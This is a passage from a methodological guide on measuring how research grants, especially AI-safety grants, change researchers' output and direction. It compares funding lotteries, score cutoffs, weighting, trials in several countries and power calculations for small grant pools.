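$$\frac{10\times0.7+10\times0.3}{20}-\frac{20\times0.6+5\times0.2}{25}=0.50-0.52=-0.02$$

Half the winners are empirical researchers, compared with a fifth of the losers, even though both draws were fair. Empirical researchers write fewer safety papers with or without a grant, which may be why the grants seem to have pushed people slightly away from safety.

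The solution is to compare winners with losers inside each group and then average the differences, weighting each group by its number of entrants:

$$\text{effect}=\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\left(\bar Y_{\text{win},g}-\bar Y_{\text{lose},g}\right)=\frac{30}{45}(0.7-0.6)+\frac{15}{45}(0.3-0.2)=0.10$$

Weighting individuals gives the same answer and is easier when there are many different odds. If *p* is a person's chance of winning, each winner counts 1/*p* times and each loser 1/(1 − *p*) times. Here a winning theorist counts three times and a losing theorist one and a half times. The weighted averages are 0.567 for winners and 0.467 for losers, a difference of 0.10.

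The estimate can't include the jury's favourites in Austria. Their chance of funding, *p*, was 1, so there are no unfunded favourites to compare them with, and the weight 1/(1 − *p*) is undefined.

Odds can be unequal without anyone intending it. New Zealand funded 3 of 116 Explorer applications in its first round and 15 of 65 in 2021. If an evaluator pooled those rounds, winners would come disproportionately from the later one and so would have had less time to publish than the losers, on average. An applicant with two proposals in the same draw has two chances. The size of a request also affects its odds. Suppose £50,000 is left, one entrant wants £50,000 and two want £25,000 each. Staff go down a random list, skipping anything they can't afford. The large proposal wins only if it comes first, which happens a third of the time, so each small one wins two-thirds of the time.

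None of this is a problem if the funder keeps more than a list of winners and also records either each person's odds or the full list of entrants and the exact rule for the draw. With the entrants and the rule, an evaluator can estimate each person's odds by rerunning the draw thousands of times on a computer and counting how often that person wins.

### The New Zealand trial

In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the random draw for the Explorer Grants to estimate the effect of winning research funding. They compared shortlisted researchers who won the draw with those who lost, following 88 people for an average of 3.8 years. They report rate ratios, which divide the winners' rate of publication or citation by the losers' rate, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

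| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The best estimate is that lottery winners wrote 9.5 papers for every 10 by losers, with a 95% *credible interval* of 6.7 to 13.9. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, the true number has a 95% probability of being in that interval.

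Barnett and colleagues conclude that funding had no clear impact on output, which is weaker than saying that it had none. The intervals make it unlikely that a grant raised either publications or citations by half, but they leave plenty of room for smaller effects in both directions. The New Zealand interval easily includes a 20% fall in publications, as well as Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff estimates for the NIH, which were increases of about 20% for fellowships and 7% for research grants.

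The type of grant also matters. An Explorer Grant provides NZ$150,000 (about €92,000) over at most two years and covers only the research's working expenses, so it can't support a career the way a fellowship that pays a full salary can. The council also intended the grants for early ideas with little supporting data. Some of these were bound to fail, and a failed idea may produce no paper. A paper from the end of a two-year grant would have had little time to collect citations. Applicants who lost the draw could apply again in later rounds, and some may have won. If so, a comparison based on the original draw measures an intention-to-treat effect, which would be smaller than the effect of receiving the money.

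The trial did not measure research direction, but an evaluator could still do so by comparing the text of the same 88 people's later papers with their original proposals. If losers kept as close to their proposals as winners did, the grants probably had little influence on what people worked on. This comparison would not require a new lottery, though the result would be imprecise with so few people.

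### Lotteries whose outcomes nobody has measured

The British Academy's draw is far larger, and two of the New Zealand researchers, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, are evaluating it. The results published so far cover who applies and who wins, but not what the winners did afterwards. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because the grants last up to two years, which made three years too short to collect full data on research outcomes. With hundreds of people in each round, this lottery should eventually give much narrower intervals than New Zealand's. But its grants are worth about £10,000 and support the humanities and social sciences, so the results may be a poor guide to the effects of a grant that pays a machine-learning researcher for two years.

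The Volkswagen Foundation missed a better opportunity, because its lottery had created a randomised control group that its evaluators did not follow. It spent about 1.5% of the scheme's grant budget on an outside evaluation, which surveyed and interviewed the people who got money. The evaluators left out unsuccessful applicants, citing European data protection law and the large number of applicants, 5,051 over the life of the scheme. But a comparison group needed only the fundable proposals that lost the draw. With 60 proposals in the draw, including the jury's 15 choices, and about 11 further winners, that would be about 34 people a year.

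### Whether grants work, and whether chance chooses as well as a panel

Comparing a funding lottery's winners with its losers measures the effect of the grant, though people often treat it as a test of lotteries. The New Zealand trial can't show whether a lottery picks worse projects than a panel. Reviewers there never ranked the fundable proposals, so we don't know which ones a panel would have chosen.

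The Volkswagen design allows a comparison between projects chosen by the jury and projects chosen by lot, but that comparison can mislead a funder that wants to change what people work on. Suppose researchers chosen by the jury devote 70% of their later work to safety and would have devoted 65% without the grant, while those chosen by lot devote 50% and would have devoted 35%. The grants raised the share of safety work by 5 points in the jury's group and 15 points in the lottery group, even though the jury's group still ends up 20 points higher. The jury is therefore the better choice for a funder that wants to support the most committed researchers, but not for one that wants to change research direction.

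Nobody could observe the 65%, because all the jury's favourites got grants. To estimate it, a funder has to leave some favourites without grants. It could enter them in the main draw, or give them better odds than other applicants, say 90%, and record those odds. At 90%, with 15 favourites a year, only one or two would miss out each year, so it would take many years to learn much from them.

Some of the evidence on how well reviewers choose comes from machine learning. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compares ways a leading machine-learning conference could have filled extra places from 10,625 papers it rejected. Papers with the highest average scores later earned more citations than papers chosen at random. When the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted that year, the high scorers' average citation percentile was 7.75 points above that of papers with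 one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as the random choices.

So reviewers' average scores contain information even among rejected papers. But Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including some that no funder would have entered in a lottery. Data on later citations were available for only 69.8% of the eligible papers. And because the conference had rejected every paper in the sample, the study shows which work succeeds without acceptance but not which work would have gained most from it.

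### How reliable are rankings near the funding line?

Drawing lots near the line costs little if reviewers can't tell those proposals apart anyway. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, tested this with the SNSF's own scores. (Several of them worked there.) Their model treats a score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the proposal, the strictness of the reviewer and random error. From the model they calculate each proposal's expected rank:

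$$\text{expected rank of } i = 1+\sum_{k\neq i}\Pr(k \text{ is at least as good as } i)$$

If proposal A has two rivals, one with a 40% chance of being better and the other with a 10% chance, its expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. The model also gives a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers. Any proposal whose range crosses that line is a candidate for the draw.

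Heyard and colleagues applied this method to the 79 fellowship proposals that five panels discussed in early 2020. In three panels, it clearly separated the proposals to fund from those to reject. In each of the other two, four proposals would have entered a lottery for two places. The draws are this small partly because the SNSF used ranges with only a 50% chance of containing a proposal's true rank, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice to keep the draws small. A 95% range would be much wider and would send more proposals to the draw, which would be better for evaluation.

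The intraclass correlation measures how far reviewers agree, and is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It was between 0.31 and 0.50 for the fellowship proposals, which were the middle group left after panels had set aside the clearly good and clearly bad ones. In a larger scheme, where the data covered the whole range of quality, it was between 0.82 and 0.85. The lower agreement in the middle group doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were worse judges, because the proposals they scored differed much less in quality. The estimated variance in quality was at most 0.18 in that group, compared with 1.13 in the larger scheme.

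Studies elsewhere have found similar results. When two Finnish panels assessed the same proposals, their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The average scores of the outside reviewers agreed equally well, so the panels' discussions had not improved agreement. Wang's literature review cites a reanalysis of Australian scores by Graves and colleagues, in which 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with a different set of reviewers. That 59% includes grants that would have lost only rarely, but only 9% of the 2,705 applications won funding under every set of reviewers.

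Low agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that proposals near the line are equally good, because a few reviewers might miss real differences. There is some evidence that such differences don't matter much. Extra US government money briefly let an NIH institute fund 165 research grants that had missed its payline, and according to Wang, these had about the same citation impact per dollar as 458 that had met it. The comparison could have missed a modest difference, though.

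### Objections to drawing lots

The most common complaint about lotteries is that they are unfair to better proposals. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if every proposal above a threshold enters with equal odds, a weaker one can win while a clearly stronger one loses. One Leeds applicant found it frustrating that a lower-scoring proposal could have beaten theirs.

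A funder can avoid most such cases by funding the clear winners outright and drawing only among proposals that reviewers can't separate, though this makes the experiment smaller. Defenders of lotteries also argue that the existing system is already partly random. Heyard and colleagues quote Fang and Casadevall, who describe grant review as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". This argument is good for proposals near the funding line but poor for those at the top, where reviewers agree much more.

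Applicants seem to accept lotteries for small, risky grants. In New Zealand, 63% of survey respondents approved of the draw for Explorer Grants, but only 40% wanted it in other schemes. Few people replied, most of them had won, and winners were much more supportive. At Leeds, 12 of 31 applicants answered a questionnaire. Seven said the lottery had not affected their decision to apply, and three said it had discouraged them. Public funders also have to justify allocating taxpayers' money by chance. Switzerland's highest court accepted random selection in 2012 as long as the procedure was transparent and credible, and the SNSF reported no criticism from politicians or the press after its pilot.

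Another worry is stigma, since a researcher who won by luck may get less credit for the award. Among Volkswagen grant holders, 48% feared that the lottery could harm recipients' reputations. To prevent this, the foundation never told winners whether the jury or the lottery had chosen them, and the Austrian fund does the same. The SNSF tells everyone, and its letters to losers explain that they would have got a fellowship if there had been more money.

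These policies affect what an evaluator measures. If employers know that a grant came from a draw and discount it, the lottery estimates the effect of money with less of the usual prestige, and a grant from a panel might have a larger effect. Openness can also help the losers. *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Nature*, reports that the British Academy now tells losers whether they passed the quality threshold. According to the Academy's head of research awards, many who passed treat this as recognition and use it when they apply elsewhere. A safety funder should probably do this too, because it might keep good people in the field. It would also narrow the gap between winners and losers, but that wouldn't mean the money was useless.

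Some philosophers of science object that a draw discards expert judgement. 虎嗅网 reports their argument that a project's value depends on its methods and the existing problems it responds to, which reviewers can weigh but a random draw can't take into account. Under a partial lottery, reviewers still use this knowledge to decide which proposals are fundable and, in Austria, to choose half the winners. The funder gives up only their judgement about the proposals in the draw. This loss is small in the Swiss scheme but could be large in the British Academy's.

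A safety funder that wants to veto dangerous proposals should do so before the draw, as it would before scoring in a cutoff study. If the board vetoes a winner afterwards, funding again depends partly on its judgment, and the evaluator must still count the vetoed applicant in the winning group. The Austrian board approves the results before it sees the applicants' names, which makes favouritism difficult. One board member who opposed randomisation still called the procedure "really excellent".

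Finally, a lottery can change who applies. The British Academy's applicant pool had grown by about 70% by April 2025. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …?*, compared the lottery scheme with the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. Asian and British Asian researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. Their share of awards was 2 percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the switch, so most of the gain came from more people applying. Because a fair draw gives every entrant the same chance, the remaining gap must come from the quality threshold or from luck.

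The SNSF saw no such increase, probably because its draw affects so few people. If a lottery does change who applies, winners and losers of the same draw are still comparable, but the estimate describes people who apply to lotteries. An evaluator also can't measure the grants' effects by comparing applicants from before the switch to a lottery with applicants from after it.

More applicants also means more effort spent on unsuccessful proposals. If the number of grants stays the same, a 70% rise in applications cuts the average chance of success by about 41%. Three-quarters of the New Zealand respondents said the draw had not led them to spend less time on their proposals. Those extra hours are a waste for most funders, but they could partly benefit a safety funder if the application effect is real.

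## Marginal applicants, outside funding and spillovers

Suppose a safety funder runs a clean lottery or cutoff study and finds that its grants raise the safety share by 12 percentage points. Even if that estimate is correct, it can mislead whoever sets the next budget, because it may apply only to applicants near the funding line and the comparison is with unfunded applicants who may have found money elsewhere. The estimate can also be wrong if funded and unfunded applicants affect each other's work.

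### A few more grants, or the whole programme

A funder that has made 60 grants and is considering three more needs to know what the money would do for the applicants ranked 61 to 63. A cutoff study, or a lottery that only breaks ties at the line, comes close to measuring this. The value of the whole programme depends on the effects of all 60 grants. If a grant moves the top-ranked winner by 2 points, and the effect rises steadily to 12 points for the last winner, the average effect is 7 points, while a cutoff study would estimate about 12. This pattern is plausible in AI safety because the strongest applicants are often already committed and have other offers. The effect could instead be larger for top-ranked applicants if the highest-ranked newcomers have the projects most likely to turn into careers.

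The simplest way to estimate effects further from the cutoff is to extend the fitted lines. Suppose the average safety share at a cutoff of 70 is 30% without a grant and 42% with one. The share rises by 1 percentage point per point of score among rejected applicants, but by only 0.6 among funded ones. The estimated effect shrinks from 12 percentage points at a score of 70 to 4 at a score of 90.

Angrist and Rokkanen (2012), in *Wanna Get Away?*, tried this kind of extrapolation on Boston's selective public schools, which admit pupils by test scores and grades. They tried to estimate how much the most selective school helped pupils well above its cutoff. For pupils 15 percentiles above it, the estimated effect on maths scores changed sign when they fitted a cubic curve instead of a quadratic one.

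Their alternative uses other information about the applicants. In a sharp design, bias can only come from a link between the score and later outcomes. Let *V* be an applicant's background, such as earlier papers, field and career stage. *Conditional independence* means that background fully accounts for the link:

$$E[Y(d)\mid X,V]=E[Y(d)\mid V]\quad\text{for } d=0,1$$

Among people with the same background, those who scored 90 would then do as much safety research, on average, as those who scored 60, whether all of them had grants or none did. An evaluator could compare funded and rejected applicants with the same background, however far apart their scores, as long as every background found among the funded applicants was also found among the rejected ones.

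This assumption is partly testable. If it holds, the score should not predict the safety share among either rejected or funded applicants once the evaluator controls for background. In Boston, controlling for earlier test scores and demographics largely removed the link between score and outcome for pupils applying in ninth grade, and the effects well away from the cutoffs were similar to those at the cutoffs. If the assumption fails across the whole range of scores, it may still hold within 20 points of the cutoff. When there are few applicants, the test can miss a link that exists.

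A weaker assumption is that, among people with the same background, the score may predict how much safety research they do but not how much a grant changes it. Suppose a grant moves newcomers at the cutoff by 20 points and established safety researchers by 4. If half the applicants at the cutoff are newcomers, the average effect there is 12 points. If a quarter of all winners are newcomers, the programme's average effect is 8. The funder needs many applicants of both kinds near the cutoff, and Angrist and Rokkanen warn that this assumption is harder to test.

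Either assumption is harder to believe for a safety fund than for a school. Boston's other test scores measure much the same thing as its entrance exam, but grant reviewers also score an applicant's plans, which past papers don't reveal. Having several reviewers might help, because Rokkanen (2015), in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action*, developed a method that treats several scores as measures of one hidden factor, as *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains. For a grant, that factor would be the application's underlying strength. Reviewers' errors can put equally strong applications on opposite sides of the cutoff, which allows a comparison as long as those errors are unrelated to what applicants would go on to research.

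A funder that has moved its cutoff can also compare groups that faced different cutoffs, as Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) do in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*. The Long-Term Future Fund created two such groups when it raised its cutoff from 2.0 to 2.5. Suppose the fund followed its cutoff exactly and the average safety shares were as follows.

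| Score | First period (threshold 2.0) | Second period (threshold 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20%, rejected | 24%, rejected |
| 2.3 | 40%, funded | 30%, rejected |

At a score of 1.8, where nobody got a grant, the first group is 4 percentage points lower. If the same gap applies at 2.3, the funded applicants would have reached 26% without their grants, and the effect is 14 percentage points. FTX collapsed as the threshold changed, and this could easily have made the gap vary with score.

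An evaluator who wants to assume less can calculate a range. In the example with a cutoff of 70, funded applicants who scored 90 have an average safety share of 54%. If the share without a grant never falls as scores rise, it is at least 30% at a score of 90, and the effect is at most 24 points. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) develops bounds from such restrictions. A lower bound requires a limit on how much the outcome without a grant can change. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) discusses this approach. If the share without a grant rises by no more than 1.5 points per point of score, it is at most 60% at 90, and the effect is at least −6 points.

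### Losers who find other money

An applicant who loses may get a grant from someone else, so both designs compare winning with the applicant's next best option. To see how often unsuccessful NIH applicants found other funding, Jacob and Lefgren randomly chose 500 researchers who had applied for research grants and read the acknowledgements in papers those researchers published three to five years later. Unsuccessful applicants' papers were less likely to list NIH money, but no less likely to list at least one source of funding. The average paper listed 2.45 sources, so a project could often continue on a co-author's grant.

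Three problems weaken this evidence of replacement. A project that stopped for lack of money leaves no paper to sample, acknowledgements don't show how much each source paid, and the sample was too small for a useful cutoff estimate, so Jacob and Lefgren relied on ordinary regression. In their main data, winning an NIH grant reduced a researcher's money from the National Science Foundation by only about $22,000, a tiny fraction of the average NIH grant, but the NSF is just one of many other sources unsuccessful applicants could try. The small effect of NIH research grants on publications could therefore mean that unsuccessful applicants replaced the money, or that extra money made little difference to researchers near the cutoff.

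An evaluator who knows about everyone's other grants can estimate the effect of having any safety grant at all. If 95% of winners and 40% of losers hold one, the 12-point difference implies

$$\frac{0.12}{0.95-0.40}=\frac{0.12}{0.55}\approx 0.22$$

A safety grant from any source raises the safety share by about 22 percentage points among the 55% of applicants who would have such a grant if they won this contest but not if they lost.

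The calculation assumes that outside grants have the same effect as the funder's own. If the losers' outside grants were smaller and had half the effect, their 40% would count as 20%, and the estimate would fall to 0.12 / 0.75, or 16 points. The calculation also assumes that losing changes research direction only through money. If 4 of the 12 points arose because rejection put people off safety research, money would account for the other 8, and the estimate would be 0.08 / 0.55, or about 15 points.

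For its own budget, the funder should still start from the 12-point figure, because the people it turns away next year will also seek funding elsewhere. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, make a similar argument about Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor children. About a third of the children who joined because a lottery offered them a place would otherwise have attended another preschool. Kline and Walters argue that a small expansion should be judged against whatever each child would otherwise have done, but that any savings at other publicly funded preschools should be subtracted from its costs. Counting those savings raised Head Start's estimated benefits from roughly equal to its costs to nearly twice its costs.

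The same adjustment could matter a lot for safety grants. Suppose 100 winners receive £100,000 each, and 40 of them would otherwise have got the same amount from other safety funders. If those 40 no longer take the outside money, the programme costs £10 million but leaves other funders with £4 million to spend. If those funders give it to 40 more people and each grant has the 22-point effect, this adds the work of about 9 full-time safety researchers to the 12 implied by the original estimate.

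A comparison of winners with losers would miss most or all of those 9, since the 40 extra people may not have entered the contest. Those 9 also depend on the other funders spending the £4 million on AI safety and finding people worth funding. Where good applicants are scarcer than money, the freed £4 million might achieve very little.

### Applicants who affect each other

Both designs normally assume that funding one applicant doesn't change another's research. That assumption is doubtful in a specialised field where applicants may work together or compete for the same jobs.

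In a hypothetical example with ten winners and ten losers, three people in each group would work full-time on safety without any grants, and the other seven would do no safety work. The grants move two more winners into full-time safety work, a true effect of 20 percentage points. The table shows what an evaluator would find if something else also happened.

| What else happens | Winners in safety | Losers in safety | Estimated effect | Net gain in safety researchers |
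|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 20 points | 2 |
| A winner hires a loser to work on safety | 5 | 4 | 10 points | 3 |
| A winner shares computing credits, and a loser takes up safety half-time | 5 | 3.5 | 15 points | 2.5 |
| A winner leaves a safety job to work independently, and a loser fills it | 5 | 4 | 10 points | 3 |
| A winner hires an engineer whom a loser relied on, and the loser gives up safety | 5 | 2 | 30 points | 1 |
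| A lab gives a winner its last desk, and a newcomer who never applied leaves safety | 5 | 3 | 20 points | 1 |

When winners help losers, the grants look less effective than they are. Jacob and Lefgren note that this would bias their own estimates downwards. Losing the engineer makes the grants look more effective than they are, because the harm to the loser widens the gap and looks like a benefit to the winners. The newcomer is the easiest case to miss. The estimate is right about the applicants, but half of their gain comes at the expense of someone the evaluator isn't following.

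Displacement of this kind can cancel most of a programme's benefit. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French scheme that helped educated young people find jobs. They randomly chose what proportion of job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets would get help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), and then which individuals. After eight months, people assigned to the scheme were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help, so the scheme had very little net benefit.

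Safety grants might displace fewer people than job-search help does, because a grant can pay for a new research post, while job-search help mostly changes who gets an existing one. The risk of displacement is greatest where something other than money is scarce, such as experienced supervisors.

Even if nobody loses a job, changing one person's research direction may add little to the field. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe two applicants with similar ideas, one of whom gets a grant and publishes first. The grant has a large effect on the winner's output, but someone would have done the research anyway. A funder could easily mistake the effect on the winner for an effect on the field when funding a popular safety topic, where several groups may already be planning the same experiment.

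### What better comparisons would cost

To learn what grants do for its strongest applicants, a funder could enter them in a lottery with 90% odds of funding. That lottery would need about 2.8 times as many entrants as one with even odds to estimate the effect equally precisely. Comparing the effects of grants on strong and borderline applicants also requires a larger sample. Even with equally sized groups and even odds, estimating the difference takes about four times as many people as estimating one overall effect with the same precision.

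Outside funding is easier to track, but it still makes the effect of money harder to detect. When 95% of winners and 40% of losers hold safety grants, a study needs about 3.3 times as many applicants as it would if every winner and no loser held one.

Spillovers require a different kind of experiment. A funder could randomise whole labs, so that colleagues who share computing or ideas all win or all lose. But people in the same lab tend to do similar work, so each extra colleague adds less information than an unrelated applicant would. With *m* applicants per lab, the number needed grows by a factor of

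$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between labs. With five applicants per lab and *ρ* = 0.2, the factor is 1.8. This design still misses what happens when a winning lab hires from a losing one.

Randomising topic areas would capture more of that movement, especially if the evaluator counted everyone working on each topic and not just applicants. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) did something similar without a lottery, using quirks in the NIH's peer review rules that gave some research areas more money than others to measure the effect of funding on private companies' patents. The NIH funds enough areas to make this possible. A safety funder with 200 applicants might have ten topics of 20 people each, and at the same *ρ* of 0.2, randomising topics would require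 4.8 times as many applicants as randomising individuals.

Funding one topic can also draw researchers away from another. If a grant programme for interpretability attracts one person from an unfunded safety topic, the gap between the two topics grows by two people, but the field as a whole gains nobody.

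## Statistical power in small grant pools

These multipliers apply to grant pools that are already small. The Alignment Project, one of the largest contests in AI safety, had only 101 applicants at its final stage. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect when the grant has a real effect of a given size. A funder can calculate it before spending anything on an evaluation.

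### The smallest effect a study would probably find

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that would give a study a good chance, conventionally 80%, of a statistically significant result. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) showed that it is a multiple of the standard error.

If the grant had no effect, estimates from many repeats of the study would form a bell curve around zero, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of zero. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore counts an estimate as significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below zero.

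Now suppose the grant does have an effect, so that the curve is centred on that effect instead. In any bell curve, 80% of the estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% of them to clear the line at 1.96, the centre has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error} = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

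Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome, *n*₁ is the number of winners and *n*₀ is the number of losers. (The multiple is nearer 2.9 for a study of 40 people.)

If the UK AI Security Institute had drawn its 60 winners by lot from the 101 shortlisted proposals, the standard error would have been 0.203 standard deviations and the minimum detectable effect 0.57. That effect is 20 percentage points if safety shares have a standard deviation of 35 points, as in the earlier example.

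For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation depends on how common "yes" is. Suppose half of the losers are still working on safety five years later. The standard deviation is then √(0.5 × 0.5), or 50 percentage points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 28 points. The grants would have to raise the proportion still working on safety from 50% to 78%, or from 30 of the 60 winners to 47.

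Effects that large are plausible while the money lasts, so one round might be enough to show that grantees do the work they are paid for. Any lasting effect on research direction is probably much smaller.

Bloom's multiple is 2.49 rather than 2.8 because it assumes a one-sided test, which looks only for a positive effect. Bloom argues that a funder should cut a programme whether it does nothing or backfires, so the funder doesn't need to tell the two apart. A one-sided test would lower the figure for the 101 applicants from 0.57 to 0.50. That gain is small, and a safety funder might well want to know if grants do harm, for example by drawing people out of safety jobs they would otherwise have kept.

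### Why a cutoff needs more data

A sharp cutoff funds every applicant who scores above it and none who score below it, whereas a lottery funds some low scorers and rejects some high scorers. With a cutoff, the evaluator therefore has to estimate how much of the gap in outcomes between winners and losers comes from their scores rather than the funding. The only evidence for this is the slope of the line fitted to outcomes against scores on each side of the cutoff, and an error in the slope causes an error in the estimated effect.

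The cost is easy to calculate when scores are evenly spread. Take the *n* applicants on one side of the cutoff, whose scores cover a range of width *w*. Their average score is *w*/2 from the cutoff, and the variance of their scores is *w*²/12. The variance of the fitted line's value at the cutoff is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{(w/2)^2}{w^2/12}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+3)=\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

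An estimate from a score cutoff has four times the variance of one from a lottery, and so twice the standard error. On each side of the cutoff, one of those four parts is the uncertainty in the group's average, which a lottery has too. The other three come from extending an uncertain slope from the middle of the group to its edge. With the Alignment Project's 101 applicants, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.57 standard deviations in a lottery to about 1.1 with a cutoff.

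For the share of applicants still working on safety, the simple formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 57 percentage points, which would raise the share among winners from 50% to an impossible 107%. The formula assumes that winners' outcomes vary as much as losers', but they would hardly vary if nearly all winners stayed. Correcting for this lowers the minimum to about 46 points, so the study would probably detect the effect only if at least 96% of winners at the cutoff stayed in the field.

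The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives a more general formula. If a single slope fits both sides of the cutoff, a cutoff study needs 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as many applicants as a lottery, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and funding, which is zero in a lottery. With evenly spread scores and half the applicants funded, *ρ*² is 0.75, so the cutoff study again needs four times as many applicants.

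Applicants' scores often cluster in the middle, which helps if the cutoff is there too. Goldberger (1972), in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, calculated that if scores are normally distributed and the cutoff is at the average, a cutoff study needs π/(π − 2), or about 2.75, times as many applicants as a lottery to be equally precise. This holds even if the slopes differ on the two sides of the cutoff. Under these conditions, the Alignment Project's minimum detectable effect would be about 0.94.

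The penalty shrinks when a funder accepts only a few applicants, but only relative to a lottery that funds the same small share. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) puts it at 1.52 for normally distributed scores when 10% of applicants are above the cutoff and the lottery also funds 10%. Such a lottery is itself imprecise because it has so few winners. Compared with a lottery that funds half its entrants, the cutoff study would need 4.2 times as many people.

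All these penalties are calculated on the assumption that a straight line fits the whole range of scores and that the grant has the same effect on everyone, so *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* treats them as a likely lower bound. In practice, the evaluator also discards applicants outside the bandwidth. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, used data from four education studies and found that a cutoff study needed between 9 and 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial, mainly because of the bandwidth. With penalties of that size, the Alignment Project's minimum detectable effect would be between 1.7 and 2.3 standard deviations.

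Economists often have large enough samples for this. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Swartzentruber and Kaizar, 2022) cites a survey of 110 cutoff studies in which the median sample was 21,561 and only three studies had fewer than 500 people. Swartzentruber and Kaizar propose a better measure of a study's size, the number of people within a standard distance of the cutoff. That distance is 0.9 times the spread of the scores, divided by the fifth root of the sample size. If the Alignment Project's scores ran evenly from 0 to 100, the distance would be about 10 points, and only about 21 of the 101 applicants would be that close to the cutoff.

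With so few people, even the reported uncertainty may be wrong, because the usual confidence intervals rely on large-sample approximations. Swartzentruber and Kaizar note that simulations testing these intervals have typically used at least 500 observations.

### Smaller draws and better measurements

Most safety funders would probably randomise fewer people than the Alignment Project shortlisted. Suppose a fund draws 20 winners from 40 borderline applicants. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.316 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.89 standard deviations.

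The easiest way to increase power is to measure each applicant's research direction before the decision and adjust for it. If the earlier measure has a correlation *r* with the outcome, it accounts for *r*² of the variance, and the minimum detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.7 lowers it from 0.89 to 0.63, as if the draw had included 78 people instead of 40. A correlation that high is plausible for established researchers, who tend to stay with their topics. For people changing careers, the correlation might be only 0.3, which would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.89 to 0.84.

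The evaluator should use a regression to estimate how much weight to give each person's earlier safety share. Subtracting the earlier share from the later one gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.69 when the correlation between them is 0.7. When the correlation is 0.3, the minimum detectable effect is 1.05, which is worse than ignoring the earlier share.

A less noisy outcome measure also makes smaller effects detectable. Someone who spends half their time on safety and publishes four papers could easily have one safety paper or three, depending on which projects worked out. If this kind of chance causes 40% of the variation in safety shares, measuring people's working time directly would lower the smallest detectable effect for the Alignment Project from 20 percentage points to 15.

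Following every loser of the draw also helps, because losers add precision without costing the funder another grant. In a practice problem from Jakiela's *Power Calculations*, 200 people apply for 50 places, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.46 standard deviations. It would be 0.56 if the same 50 places went to half of a group of 100. A fund with 20 grants could lower its minimum detectable effect from 0.89 to 0.69 by drawing from 120 fundable applicants instead of 40. However many losers it added, it could not get below 0.63, because there would still be only 20 winners. It shouldn't admit weak proposals just to enlarge the draw, though, since some of them would win.

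A moderately uneven split between treatment and control groups reduces statistical power only slightly. Bloom calculates that dividing a fixed sample 70/30 instead of 50/50 raises the minimum detectable effect by 9%. In a large job training trial, Bloom and colleagues assigned two-thirds of applicants to the programme and one-third to the control group because staff wanted to turn fewer people away.

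Small effects still require large numbers. To detect 0.2 standard deviations, which is 7 percentage points of safety share, a lottery with equal groups needs

$$N=4\left(\frac{2.8}{0.2}\right)^2=784\text{ applicants}$$

That is nearly everyone who applied to the Alignment Project. The British Academy's lottery could come close if half of the roughly 660 entrants in a round won. The table converts standard deviations into percentage points of safety share using the same 35-point standard deviation as before.

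| Design | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | In points of safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 60 winners among 101 | 0.57 | 20 |
| Cutoff, same 101, normal scores | 0.94 | 33 |
| Cutoff, same 101, evenly spread scores | 1.13 | 40 |
| Cutoff, same 101, with a bandwidth (9 to 17 times the sample) | 1.70 to 2.34 | 60 to 82 |
| Lottery, 20 winners among 40 | 0.89 | 31 |
| The same, with an earlier measure correlated 0.7 | 0.63 | 22 |
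| Lottery, 392 winners among 784 | 0.20 | 7 |

### When winning does not decide who gets money

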